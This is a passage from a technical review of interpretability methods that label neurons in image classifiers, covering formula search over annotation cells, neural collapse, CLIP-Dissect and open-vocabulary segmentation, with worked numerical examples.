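The annotations limit what even a perfect search over formulas of any length can find. In a dataset with K labels, each item (an image or a pixel) has a row of K ones and zeros that records which labels apply to it. Items with identical rows form a group called a cell.

All items in a cell have the same row, so each label has the same value for all of them. NOT, AND and OR calculate their result only from the values of their parts, so a formula built from the labels is also constant within a cell, however many operators it has. Every formula therefore picks out a union of whole cells, and none matches a concept that applies to only some of the items in a cell.

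Conversely, any union of cells can be expressed by a formula. A formula picks out one cell by using AND to join every label its items have and the negation of every label they lack. Joining several such formulas with OR gives the union of their cells. Formulas of unlimited length can therefore express every union of cells and nothing else.

Each photograph in the ImageNet competition has one class label, so the labels divide the photographs into 1,000 cells, one per class. INVERT's 473 higher categories are unions of these cells. With these labels, INVERT can combine classes in any way but cannot describe part of one. Broden's cells are smaller because its labels overlap.

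Some combinations of labels never occur in the dataset, so scores can't distinguish between formulas that differ only on those combinations. La Rosa and Gilpin describe a neuron for which beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". This suggests that the neuron ignores ball pits in dining rooms, but the dataset has no examples of them. "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit" picks out exactly the same pixels, so it has the same score. Telling the two formulas apart would require testing the neuron on pictures of ball pits in dining rooms, which nobody has done.

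### A worked example: floppy ears

Suppose a dataset contains 200 pictures of dogs, each labeled only "dog", and a neuron is active only on the 40 that show floppy ears. All 200 pictures are in one cell, so the best formula is "dog", with an IoU of 40/200, or 0.20.

Now add a label for brown coats. Of the 200 dogs, 50 are brown, and 30 of those have floppy ears. The label splits the dogs into two cells, which allow three formulas that pick out any dogs:

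| Formula | Dogs picked out | Of these, active | Dogs picked out or active | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 200 | 40 | 200 | 0.20 |
| dog AND brown | 50 | 30 | 60 | 0.50 |
| dog AND NOT brown | 150 | 10 | 180 | 0.06 |

The neuron responds only to ears, but the highest-scoring combination of labels is "dog AND brown", with an IoU of 0.50, far above Network Dissection's cut-off of 0.04. This label makes the neuron appear to respond to colour.

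A significance test would not help. If ears and coat colour were unrelated, about 10 of the 40 floppy-eared dogs would be brown, and the probability of 30 or more being brown would be below one in a billion. The association is real, but it exists only because floppy ears are more common among the brown dogs in this dataset.

Longer formulas would not help either. In general, suppose that cell i has n_i items, that the neuron is active on a_i of them, and that it is active on A items in total. A formula that picks out a set S of cells then has

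IoU = Σ a_i / (A + Σ (n_i − a_i)), summed over the cells in S

This equals 1 only if S contains every active item and no inactive ones, which is possible only if no cell contains both. The brown cell has 30 active dogs and 20 inactive ones, so no formula can score above 0.50. If someone labelled the ears in all 200 pictures, the cells would split again and "dog AND floppy ears" would score 1.

Mixed cells do show where to look for a missing concept. Someone who compared the 30 brown dogs that activate the neuron with the 20 that don't might notice a difference in their ears. But a cell can also be mixed because the neuron is unreliable. Mu and Andreas list noisy activations, mistakes by the neuron and concepts missing from Broden as possible reasons for behaviour their formulas don't explain, and an IoU score is not enough to distinguish between these.

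Labels don't have to come from human annotators. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) extends formula search to an open vocabulary, which accepts any word or phrase.

### Do long formulas fit noise?

More labels make more concepts expressible, but they also make it easier to fit chance patterns in a neuron's activations. As cells become smaller, a long formula can select just those where the neuron happened to be active. The best formula of up to ten labels always scores at least as high as the best single label, so IoU is likely to rise somewhat even for a neuron with random activations. La Rosa and colleagues warn that longer formulas can raise IoU artificially.

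The same doubt applies to another of Mu and Andreas's results. When they described each channel with one label, only 42% of the labels found belonged to a single channel. When they used formulas combining three labels, 97% of the formulas did, which they interpret as a sign that channels are specialised. But there are billions of three-label formulas, so two channels would rarely share one even if the third label were arbitrary.

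Mu and Andreas found some evidence that the formulas capture more than noise. The network classifies scenes more accurately when channels with high IoU are active, with a correlation of 0.31, and this correlation strengthens as formulas get longer. It would probably weaken if the extra labels fitted only noise.

They also used formulas to predict how the network would respond to edited pictures. A channel for water that is not blue contributes strongly to the output for "swimming hole". When they made the water in a swimming-hole picture blue, the network's answer changed to "grotto", and several other networks made the same mistake. Another channel contributes to "clean room" and also responds to igloos, and pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the answer to "clean room". These tests are stronger evidence than a higher IoU because the search did not use the edited pictures.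 But the tests used formulas of three labels, so they provide little evidence about the seventh or tenth label in a long formula.

La Rosa and colleagues tested whether a formula's region is enough to activate the neuron. They hid everything else in the picture and compared the neuron's activations before and after, scoring a perfect match as 1. Single labels averaged 0.62 and three-label formulas 0.57, although the formulas had the higher IoU. The scores vary widely between neurons, so this is weak evidence that the formulas are worse, and no evidence that they are better.

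INVERT's p-value only partly addresses the objection, because it is calculated as if the winning formula had been chosen in advance. That formula is actually the best of thousands the search tried, and chance matches become more likely as the vocabulary grows.

A simple safeguard is to search for the formula on half of the images and score it on the other half. A formula that fits noise should score much lower on the second half. But "Dog AND brown" would keep most of its score of 0.50, because brown dogs have floppy ears more often than other dogs do in both halves. Exposing that mistake would require pictures of brown dogs with upright ears and of floppy-eared dogs in other colours.

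## Do networks represent distinctions finer than their training classes?

Adding a label for floppy ears helps only if some neuron responds to floppy ears. Training gives an image classifier no direct reward for telling blue-eyed huskies from brown-eyed ones, since the right answer for both is "husky". The network may therefore respond to all huskies alike, in which case there would be nothing finer than the class to map.

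### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, described a pattern that seems to confirm this worry. They kept training image classifiers after the networks classified nearly every training image correctly. Training can continue past this point because the loss, the quantity training reduces, keeps falling as the network assigns higher probabilities to the correct classes.

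They studied the last layer before the output. Let h be the list of activations that an image produces there, and μ_c the average of h over the training images of class c. As training continued, four things happened together, which they named neural collapse:

1. The activations of each class shrank towards the class average, so h − μ_c approached zero.
2. The class averages spread out evenly around their common centre. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two approached −1/(C−1), which for three classes means 120 degrees.
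3. The output weights for each class lined up with that class's average.
4. The network's decision became equivalent to choosing the class with the nearest average.

They found this in three families of networks (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven datasets, including ImageNet. If the first change were complete, each last-layer neuron would have exactly the same activation for every husky in the training set, so nothing computed from that layer could separate the blue-eyed ones from the rest.

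New images behave differently, however. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured collapse as

variation within classes / variation between class averages

This ratio often fell close to zero on training images but never on test images. They also point out that if ten equally common classes were grouped into two sets of five, full collapse on test images would leave the layer with only two possible outputs, and no classifier using that layer could score above 20% on the original ten classes.

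In a small preliminary experiment, Hui and colleagues found that the last hidden layer collapsed most and the first hidden layer least, so earlier layers may keep more detail. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) cautions that collapse may not occur in standard training, and *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) notes that standard training does not enforce it.

### Recovering ten classes from five labels

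Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, tested whether finer distinctions survive in a network that shows collapse. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, into five pairs: airplanes with dogs, automobiles with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships, and deer with trucks. They trained a ResNet-18 on the five merged labels until it made no errors on the training images. Their measures of the first two signs of collapse approached zero, as expected.

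The remaining variation still reflected the original classes. In the trained network, airplanes stayed closer to other airplanes than to dogs, whereas in a fully collapsed layer the two distances would be equal. This grouping by original class appeared earlier in training than the grouping by merged label.

Yang and colleagues then tried to recover the original classes without using their labels:

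1. For each merged class, they reduced the last-layer activations of the training images to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together.
2. They split the points into two clusters with k-means, which groups points around a chosen number of centres.
3. They treated the resulting ten clusters as labels and trained a linear classifier, a simple kind of probe, to predict them from the layer's activations.
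4. They tested this classifier on new images, using the original ten classes as the correct answers.

It scored over 93%, about the same as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. Hui and colleagues reason that a fully collapsed layer could have scored at most 50%, because each merged class contains two original classes of equal size.

A layer can look collapsed and still separate groups within a merged class. Suppose the averages of two merged classes lie 100 units apart, and that within one of them the airplanes and the dogs form clusters 1 unit apart, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The variance within that merged class is about 0.26 and the variance between the class averages is 2,500, a ratio of about 0.0001. But the gap between the two clusters is ten times the standard deviation of each, so a clustering method can find them easily. IoU, which uses a single threshold, would probably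 miss a difference this small.

The finer structure also remained after 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data). The distances between the original classes still differed, and t-SNE showed separate clusters.

In a reverse experiment, Yang and colleagues split each of the ten classes at random to make 20 labels. The activations first formed ten clusters, and some of that grouping remained at the end of training. Both the pictures and the labels therefore shape the layer.

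Yang and colleagues helped the recovery method by telling it how many original classes each merged class contained, which nobody would know for the varieties of husky that a network might distinguish. They also tried every way of matching the unnamed clusters to classes and reported the best score. Choosing the best match matters little, since randomly formed clusters would still score only about 50%.

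The type of network matters more. A DenseNet-121 gave similar results to the ResNet, but a VGG-18 did not separate the original classes within a merged class, even early in training. Yang and colleagues could not explain this exception. VGG networks are common in the neuron-labelling literature, and HINT's neuron 445 is in one. The effect's strength also varied with the training settings.

### Similar subclasses stay mixed

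Airplanes and dogs are far easier to tell apart than two kinds of husky. For a more realistic test, Yang and colleagues used CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes are officially divided into 20 groups of five similar classes. They trained a ResNet-18 on the 20 group labels and used t-SNE to visualize the last layer.

The classes separated only partly. In one group of vehicles, bicycles and motorcycles stayed mixed but were separate from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Among the invertebrates, crabs and lobsters stayed mixed. When Yang and colleagues formed the 20 groups at random instead, the classes within each group separated much better.

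A leaf class in a real hierarchy contains things that people consider similar, so distinguishing between them is more like telling bicycles from motorcycles than airplanes from dogs. The 93% result is therefore a poor guide to how well a network separates blue-eyed from brown-eyed huskies.

### Why coarse labels favour shared features

Hong, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?*, offer a theory of why a network might not distinguish similar subclasses. They model an image as a set of patches. Some patches show a feature common to every ordinary image of a class, others show a feature specific to one subclass, and the rest are noise. At the start of training, a few neurons in their two-layer network happen to respond to each feature. Hong and colleagues call these the feature's detector neurons.

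All detectors start at about the same strength. Suppose the training set has 1,000 dog pictures, 100 from each of ten breeds, and the only label is "dog". All 1,000 pictures show the ear shape common to dogs, but only the 100 poodles show poodle curls. In each pass through the data, the ear detectors are active on ten times as many pictures as the curl detectors, and training strengthens them about ten times as fast. For k subclasses,

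growth of common-feature detectors ≈ k × growth of subclass-feature detectors

up to a constant factor.

The curl detectors don't catch up later. Once the ear detectors are strong enough to classify the pictures correctly, the loss is small, so the training updates shrink and every detector grows more slowly. The common-feature detectors finish with a response of about log d, where d is the number of values in a patch. The subclass detectors finish with at most about (log d)/k, which is close to zero if k is large enough.

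Training on breed labels removes the imbalance. The output for "poodle" learns from poodle pictures, which show the ear shape and the curls equally often, so both kinds of detector grow at similar rates.

Hong and colleagues' experiments fit the theory but do not test it directly, because they measured accuracy rather than how strongly any detector neuron responded. They trained a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, on a larger version of ImageNet with labels from different levels of the WordNet tree, then trained it further on the usual 1,000 classes. Finer initial labels led to higher final accuracy. In a second experiment, with photographs of plants and animals, finer labels also reduced errors in sorting them into 11 broad groups, but only up to about 1,000 subclasses, after which errors rose again.

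### Reconciling the two results

In one result, hidden subclasses are recovered almost perfectly, while the other predicts that a network barely detects them. The main reason for the difference is probably that Hong and colleagues assume every ordinary training image of a class has a common feature, so the network can rely on it and neglect other features. In the first result, airplanes and dogs share a label but have no obvious common feature that the other merged classes lack. The network has to learn what each looks like to label them correctly, so the two remain distinguishable.

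Bicycles and motorcycles share features, such as two wheels and handlebars, and they stayed mixed. The comparison between official and random CIFAR-100 groups therefore agrees with the theory, although the random groups also differ in other ways, such as how similar their classes look overall.

Hui and colleagues found a further hint by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with two labels, "objects" for four kinds of vehicle and "animals" for four kinds of animal, and then training it further on the eight original classes. Versions of the network that had collapsed more on the two labels ended with lower accuracy on the eight. They report that linear probes, without further training of the network, did much worse, but they give no figures. The same type of network thus seems to lose more detail on the same photographs when the groups are natural.

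The number of subclasses also matters. Each merged class in Yang and colleagues' main experiment had two subclasses, so the theory would predict a growth difference of only about a factor of two. And a probe can detect even a weak response if there is little noise.

By this reasoning, a network is likely to represent a husky's eye colour only weakly if the muzzle and coat are enough to identify the breed. The representation could be stronger if eye colour helped the network distinguish huskies from another breed in its training classes.

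### Longer training and larger models

A network may learn a distinction finer than its training classes and then lose it as training continues. Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, studied supervised contrastive learning, which trains a network to give images of the same class similar activations. In a small simulation with two classes of two subclasses each, all four subclasses were well separated at epoch 45, but the subclasses within each class later merged.

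Xue and colleagues' analysis of a simplified linear model suggests why the subclasses merge. Many sets of weights minimise the training loss, and some of them keep the subclasses apart on new images. But the set with the smallest weights ignores the subclass feature, and Xue and colleagues argue that training tends towards such simpler solutions. *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) describes this merging as a known drawback of the method, because the lost variation may be useful for other tasks. Yang and colleagues saw no merging in 1,000 epochs, but they used the ordinary classification loss, so the two experiments don't contradict each other.

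Larger tests need images with labels finer than the training classes. *Hypernym Bias* (2025) extends the measures of neural collapse from the 1,000 ImageNet classes to broader WordNet categories, but not to finer ones.

Biology has suitable data. Gu, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *BioCLIP 2*, trained a large vision transformer on 214 million images of living things by matching each picture to text that gives its species name and place in the biological classification. This text says nothing about sex or age. They then tested whether the model's output for a picture, a list of numbers called an embedding, distinguishes males from females and juveniles from adults. For two groups A and B within a species, they measured separation as

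‖μ_A − μ_B‖² / (σ_A² + σ_B²)

where μ is a group's average embedding and σ its spread. Separation increased as they raised the amount of training data from 1 million to 214 million images, even though the species themselves formed tighter clusters.

Gu and colleagues explain how differences within a species, such as those between juveniles and adults, can survive training. The training loss depends on how well an image's embedding aligns with the text embedding of each species. If juveniles and adults differ in a direction at right angles to all the species' text embeddings, the difference doesn't affect this alignment, so the loss creates no pressure to remove it. Their measurements confirm that differences within species increasingly lie in such directions. They have not proved why the separation within species grows.

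This is good evidence that training on class labels need not erase finer distinctions at scale. But the model began with the weights of CLIP, which was trained on general images and captions and may already have represented age and sex to some degree. Gu and colleagues also mixed general captioned images into the training data.

On a set of natural-world tasks that includes telling juveniles from adults, simple classifiers scored 83.7% using embeddings from DINOv2, a self-supervised model that learned from images without labels. They scored 75.8% using embeddings from a classifier trained on the larger version of ImageNet, and 89.1% using those from BioCLIP 2. Training without labels thus has no clear advantage here, though the models also differ in their training images.

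### A layer can separate what no neuron separates

All these measurements concern whole layers or embeddings, whereas neuron labelling needs a single neuron that responds to the distinction. Yang and colleagues prove that a simple network trained on four well-separated clusters of data with only two labels keeps apart the clusters that share a label. They also show that at least an eighth of the hidden neurons very probably respond differently to two such clusters, because the neurons' random starting weights happen to favour one cluster over the other and training preserves the difference. But the proof covers only a limited number of training steps in a network with one hidden layer, so it doesn't guarantee that such neurons exist in a full-sized classifier.

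Two neurons are enough to show how a layer can separate subclasses that neither neuron separates alone. The activations below are invented, for eight pictures of huskies:

| Eye colour | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 2 minus neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| blue | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| blue | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| blue | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| brown | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| brown | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| brown | 7 | 6 | −1 |
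| brown | 9 | 8 | −1 |

Neuron 2 has an AUC of 0.625 for blue eyes, because it is more active on the blue-eyed dog in 10 of the 16 pairs of one blue-eyed and one brown-eyed dog. Neuron 1 has the same AUC for brown eyes. No threshold on either neuron sorts more than five of the eight pictures correctly. Both neurons respond mostly to something else, perhaps how much of the picture the dog fills, which hides the small effect of eye colour.

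Subtracting one activation from the other cancels the shared part. The difference is 1 for every blue-eyed husky and −1 for every brown-eyed one, so its AUC is 1. The next layer can also calculate this difference by giving the two neurons weights of −1 and 1.

With more pictures in the same pattern, the single neurons look even less informative. For n huskies of each eye colour, each neuron's AUC is 0.5 + 1/(2n), which is 0.51 for 50 of each, practically chance. A probe on both neurons would still classify every picture correctly. Even with perfect eye-colour labels, a method that scores one neuron at a time would find no match. To find one, it would have to score directions such as "neuron 2 minus neuron 1".

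## Can a neuron be matched against any word or phrase?

Labelling a neuron that responds to floppy ears requires knowing which pictures show floppy ears. In the methods described so far, annotators supplied that information. An image-text model can replace them because it scores how well any phrase matches a picture, including phrases that no annotator used.

### How CLIP compares a picture with a phrase

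Most of these methods use CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. It consists of two networks. The image encoder turns a picture x into a list of numbers v, and the text encoder turns a phrase t into a list u of the same length. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two:

s(x, t) = (v · u) / (‖v‖ ‖u‖)

CLIP learned from a very large number of captioned pictures. A batch of N pictures and their N captions gives N² possible pairs, of which N are correct. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the scores of the correct pairs and lower the rest. CLIP can then classify a picture without further training by scoring it against the name of each class and choosing the class with the highest score. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) points out that CLIP cannot write captions, so someone has to supply the phrases.

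*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) puts each word into several short captions, such as "a {} in an image", and averages the results. Earlier work found that CLIP places pictures and texts in two separate regions of the space, so the paper also subtracts the average picture vector from every picture vector and the average text vector from every phrase vector. Because of this separation, a single raw score means little unless it is compared with the scores of other phrases on the same picture, or of the same phrase on other pictures.

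### CLIP-Dissect, step by step

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, use these scores to label neurons:

1. Score every reference picture against every phrase on a list. This gives a matrix P with a row for each picture and a column for each phrase.
2. Run the same pictures through the network under study and record the neuron's activation on each, averaged over the grid.
3. Compare the activations with each column of P, and keep the phrase that agrees best.

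The pictures need no labels, and the phrases can come from any text. Oikarinen and Weng normally use the 20,000 most common English words. Labelling five layers of a ResNet-50 took them less than four minutes, while Network Dissection took more than four hours.

The comparison in the third step matters a great deal. Taking the cosine between the activations and a column of P works badly, probably because it gives too much weight to pictures that barely activate the neuron. The function that worked best, SoftWPMI, first turns each picture's scores into probabilities over the list:

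p(t | x) = exp(10 P(x, t)) / Σ exp(10 P(x, u)), summed over all phrases u on the list

It then measures how well the phrase fits the neuron's strongest pictures, and compares this with how well it fits the strongest pictures of the other neurons in the layer:

m(t) = Π [ 1 + w(x) ( p(t | x) − 1 ) ], multiplied over all pictures x

score(t) = log m(t) − log m̄(t)

Here m̄(t) is the average of m(t) over all neurons in the layer, and w(x) is the assumed chance that picture x shows the neuron's concept. Oikarinen and Weng set w to 0.998 for the strongest picture, lower it evenly to 0.97 for the hundredth, and use 0 for all others, which then contribute a factor of 1 and have no effect. Keeping w slightly below 1 for the top hundred prevents one odd picture from ruling out a phrase.

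Suppose that a neuron responds to floppy-eared dogs, that only three pictures count, and that w is 1 for each. All the probabilities here are invented:

| Phrase | p(t \| x) on each picture | m(t) | Layer average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal | 0.48 | 0.111 | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| dog | 0.24 | 0.014 | 0.002 | 1.9 |
| floppy-eared dog | 0.20 | 0.008 | 0.0002 | 3.7 |

CLIP rates "animal" as the most probable phrase on all three pictures, but "animal" also fits the pictures of many other neurons. The method picks "floppy-eared dog" because it fits this neuron 40 times better than it fits the average neuron. This requires no labels for ears, but the method would return "dog" if "floppy-eared dog" were not on the list.

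### How much the word list matters

Oikarinen and Weng measured how the list affects the labels chosen for the output neurons of an ImageNet classifier, where the correct label is the class name. They used a language model to rate how similar each chosen label was to the correct one, with 1 meaning identical. They used the same reference pictures each time.

| List of phrases | Similarity to the correct names |
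|---|---|
| Broden's labels | 0.42 |
| 3,000 words | 0.42 |
| 10,000 words | 0.47 |
| 20,000 words | 0.53 |
| The 1,000 class names | 0.97 |

With the class names as the list, CLIP-Dissect gave 95% of the neurons exactly the right name (15.9% with cosine in place of SoftWPMI), so the low scores further up the table come mainly from the lists, not from CLIP. A list of single common words, for example, has no entry for most dog breeds. The list of class names has an unfair advantage because every entry is the right answer for some neuron, and nobody has such a list for hidden neurons.

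The reference pictures don't have to show the concept. Oikarinen and Weng repeated the test with pictures from CIFAR-100, which they say has no dogs or birds. CLIP-Dissect still found the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog neurons and the correct species for 22 of 59 bird neurons. It identified two heron neurons from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. An IoU method could not do this, because a concept that never appears in the pictures always has an IoU of 0. This ability also makes labels for hidden neurons harder to check, since a person looking at the exemplars may find nothing that supports or contradicts the label.

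CLIP-Dissect can mislabel a neuron even when the right word is on its list. It labelled one neuron in the first layer of a ResNet-152 "zebra", although the neuron probably detects stripes and the method uses "stripes" for neurons in another network. CLIP scores the whole picture, and pictures with strong stripes often show zebras. CLIP-Dissect also missed another neuron's response to white backgrounds.

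CLIP-Dissect also returns a best-matching phrase for every neuron, however poor the fit. Dalal (2024), in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction over Background Knowledge*, reports that CLIP-Dissect gave the 64 neurons of a scene classifier only 22 distinct labels. One of those neurons, labelled "restaurants", was active on 55% of new restaurant pictures and 59% of pictures found with other labels.

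A minimum score filters out some of the bad labels. Oikarinen and Weng had two people judge labels against each neuron's ten strongest pictures, counting a match as 1 and a partial match as 0.5. The labels averaged 0.66. They chose a cut-off so that labels above it averaged 0.75 and labels below it averaged 0.53. About 78% of the neurons in their ResNet-50 passed. *From Colors to Classes* (2025), which applies CLIP-Dissect to vision transformers, adapts the cut-off to each model. However, ratings based on a neuron's strongest pictures can't show that a label is too broad.

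### Looking only at the active region

Two methods address the zebra problem by showing CLIP less of the picture. FALCON, from Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations*, crops each exemplar around the region that activates the neuron. It then uses CLIP to find matching captions in a collection such as LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned pictures from the web. It ranks the words in those captions, so nobody has to write a list of phrases. FALCON also removes concepts found in the pictures that activate the neuron least. *CoSy* (2024), a test of several labelling methods, notes that FALCON accepts only neurons that meet certain conditions. In ResNet-18, it could be applied only to layers 2 to 4.

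*SAND* (Srinivas, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2025) hides everything outside the active region before running CLIP. The region can have any shape, so it includes less of the surroundings than a rectangular crop would. This should help with a neuron that responds to a dog's collar, but probably less with one that responds to stripes, because a patch of zebra skin still looks like a zebra.

### Masks for any phrase

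La Rosa and Gilpin take the idea down to single pixels in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*. They use an open-vocabulary segmentation model, which takes a picture and a list of phrases and assigns to each pixel the phrase that fits it best. Such models usually build on CLIP or something like it. The method has three steps:

1. The user writes several lists of phrases, each at its own level of detail. For birds, one list has species names, one has parts such as "bird's wing", and one has coloured parts such as "blue bird's wing".
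2. The segmentation model labels every pixel once for each list, so the same pixel can be "blue bird" on one list and "bird's wing" on another.
3. A beam search looks for the formula of up to three phrases with the highest IoU, separately for each of five ranges of activation.

Each added list can split the cells that limit what a formula can express, without an annotator having to outline anything. The lists need to be separate because the model can give a pixel only one phrase from each. If "animal" and "cat" were on the same list, the model could label a pixel of a cat with either phrase but not both.

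La Rosa and Gilpin first tested whether the model's masks can replace human ones. They used 512 channels from a scene classifier and the ADE20K images, and gave the segmentation model the same 150 labels the annotators had used. In the lowest activation range, the mean IoU was 0.212 with the model's masks and 0.219 with the annotators'. In the highest range, the figures were 0.079 and 0.070, respectively. Four other segmentation models scored between 0.064 and 0.082 in that range. These differences are small compared with the variation between neurons, so the two kinds of mask are about equally good by this measure.

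IoU measures how well a neuron agrees with a mask, though, not whether the mask is correct. Whether the model's masks score as well as human masks also depends on the dataset. In a smaller test on 50 neurons with Pascal VOC images, the main segmentation model scored 0.051 in the highest range and the human masks scored 0.077. The gap may arise because the model has to assign every pixel a phrase from Pascal VOC's short list, so it mislabels whatever the list leaves out.

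### Labelling a bird classifier

The method is meant for datasets without suitable masks, so La Rosa and Gilpin applied it to 2,048 channels of a network trained to recognise the bird species in CUB. They compared it with two alternatives. One keeps the human-annotated masks but has to use ADE20K's pictures of rooms and streets as the reference dataset. The other uses CUB's pictures with a closed-vocabulary segmentation model, which recognises only the labels it was trained on, including "bird" but no species.

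They also asked 100 people to rate how many of the concepts in a label were aligned, precise and relevant, from 1 (none) to 5 (all), and later discarded the responses of three of them. A concept is aligned if it appears in the active regions, precise if it has the right level of detail, and relevant if it helps with the network's task.

| Masks | Reference pictures | IoU, highest activations | Aligned | Precise | Relevant |
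|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | ADE20K | 0.052 | 3.17 | 3.08 | 1.51 |
| Closed vocabulary | CUB | 0.029 | 3.83 | 3.22 | 2.59 |
| Open vocabulary | CUB | 0.077 | 3.32 | 3.27 | 4.30 |

The closed-vocabulary model scores low on IoU because its labels, such as "bird", are far too broad. On average, a label covered 67% of a channel's active region, but the channel was active on only 3% of the pixels the label covered.

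Another kind of error came from ADE20K's annotations, where one of the best-fitting labels for a channel of the bird network was "pool table", even though CUB has no pool tables. Its IoU was 0.328, about six times the average. La Rosa and Gilpin call this a hallucination of the bird network, which is processing objects unlike anything in its training data. The overlap is real, and the channel may respond to something that pool tables share with bird pictures, such as a smooth green surface. But the label is no guide to what the channel does on bird pictures, and its high score makes it seem unusually trustworthy.

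The ratings are weaker evidence than the gap between 4.30 and 1.51 suggests. Relevance depends largely on the word list, because "black footed albatross" sounds relevant to a bird classifier whichever neuron it is attached to. Alignment is a better test of whether a label fits its neuron, and the open vocabulary scored 3.32 on it, compared with 3.83 for the closed one. La Rosa and Gilpin explain that "bird" is hard to mark down when every picture shows a bird. Raters also saw different neurons for each method. Each method had 20 questions per network, spread over the three ratings, so each average seems to rest on only about seven neurons. The study supports the claim that a suitable word list gives labels of the right kind, but it provides much less evidence about whether those labels are correct.

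### Where the two kinds of mask disagree

La Rosa and Gilpin compared labels based on human masks with labels based on model masks on ADE20K, where both kinds of mask exist. The two sets of labels shared 86% of their concepts in the lowest activation range but only 56% in the highest, which most labelling methods rely on. Many labels can therefore differ even when the IoU scores are equal.

Some differences are trivial, as when one neuron was labeled "CD player" with one kind of mask and "video player" with the other. La Rosa and Gilpin merged such concepts if they shared a parent in WordNet, excluding very general parents such as "object". This reduced ADE20K's 150 labels to 101. WordNet again had gaps, so it could not be used to merge "cushion" with "pillow".

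They attribute about 12% of the concepts to differences in the level of detail: 4% that WordNet could merge and 8% that appear together in more than three quarters of the relevant pictures, such as "mountain" and "hill". Another 17% appear together in more than half. The remaining 19% seldom or never appear together, and these are the most informative. Sometimes the segmentation model was wrong, as when it labelled vertical tanks as arcade machines. In other cases the two labels named different objects with a similar visual pattern, and the list had no phrase for that pattern.

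Looking at these cases can sometimes reveal a missing phrase. Neuron 1 of the scene classifier had the label "trade name", with an IoU of 0.093. La Rosa and Gilpin looked at its pictures and thought it responded to shops or shop windows, neither of which was on ADE20K's list. They added the phrases, generated new masks and repeated the search. The new label included the added concepts and had a higher IoU.

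They changed only the list, and the search would not have selected a phrase that fitted worse than the old ones, so the procedure is safer than writing a label by hand. Still, they chose the phrases after seeing the pictures, so the improvement should be checked on other pictures. Adding a phrase also changes the masks for the other phrases on the list, because they all compete for the same pixels. La Rosa and Gilpin saw little effect from this, but warn that it could be larger elsewhere.

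### Phrases nobody wrote and phrases CLIP cannot recognise

With an open vocabulary, nobody has to annotate each picture, but someone still has to think of the phrase. In the shop window case, a person noticed what the pictures had in common. La Rosa and Gilpin took their bird lists from the categories in CUB's annotations, where someone had already worked out which colours, shapes and parts distinguish birds, and then refined the lists several times.

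CLIP-Dissect can partly avoid this by using a huge list. A long list is harder to use with segmentation because the model has to hold a score in memory for every phrase at every pixel. La Rosa and Gilpin wanted to test the 10,000 most common English words but could not. Patterns are also a problem because segmentation models are usually tuned on captions such as "a photo of a {}", which suit objects but make little sense with "striped" or "spotted". When La Rosa and Gilpin tried other captions, the masks got worse.

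The image-text model must also recognise what the phrase describes. CLIP clearly can for many dog breeds, since CLIP-Dissect named 95% of the ImageNet neurons. Oikarinen and Weng doubt that CLIP-Dissect would work on specialised material such as astronomical images. The same doubt applies to medical signs and to the small marks that separate similar species. Srinivas and colleagues adapted SAND to medical images, which suggests that adapting a method to a specialised field can help.

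Finer attributes are harder to judge. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) retrieves the nine pictures that score highest for a phrase in a concept space built on CLIP. The pictures for "large wings" showed birds, which is sensible, but a score that responded to birds of any wing size would give the same result. The paper also measures where in a picture the model responds to "a blue-gray body". A response in the right place shows that the model can find the body, but it may still be insensitive to the colour.

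The formula for CLIP's score shows how a fine distinction can get lost. If v₁ and v₂ are the vectors of two pictures, and v₁, v₂ and the phrase vector u all have length 1, the phrase's scores on the pictures differ by

(v₁ − v₂) · u

Two pictures get the same score for a phrase whenever the difference between their embeddings is at right angles to the phrase's embedding. The image encoder may separate blue-eyed from brown-eyed huskies perfectly, yet both may get the same score for "blue-eyed husky". This is largely why the species names in BioCLIP 2 help little in telling juveniles from adults. A specialised model can therefore help with species and still fail on differences within a species.

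A small hand-sorted set of pictures is enough to test whether CLIP can recognize what a phrase describes. For example, CLIP can score 50 blue-eyed and 50 brown-eyed huskies against "blue-eyed husky". If the AUC of those scores is close to 0.5, CLIP separates the two groups no better than chance, and CLIP-Dissect has no sound basis for giving the label to any neuron, even one that responds only to blue eyes.

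## Can a model write the description itself?

The methods described so far take every label from words that someone had already written down. A generative model can write a new phrase for each neuron, so nobody has to draw up a list. But the model still has to produce the right phrase, and the method needs a way to check that phrase against the neuron.

### From captions to experiments

MILAN (Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) labels neurons with a captioning network trained on descriptions that people had written for neurons. The network describes a new neuron from its exemplars. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) reports that MILAN's descriptions are often too specific to capture a broad concept.

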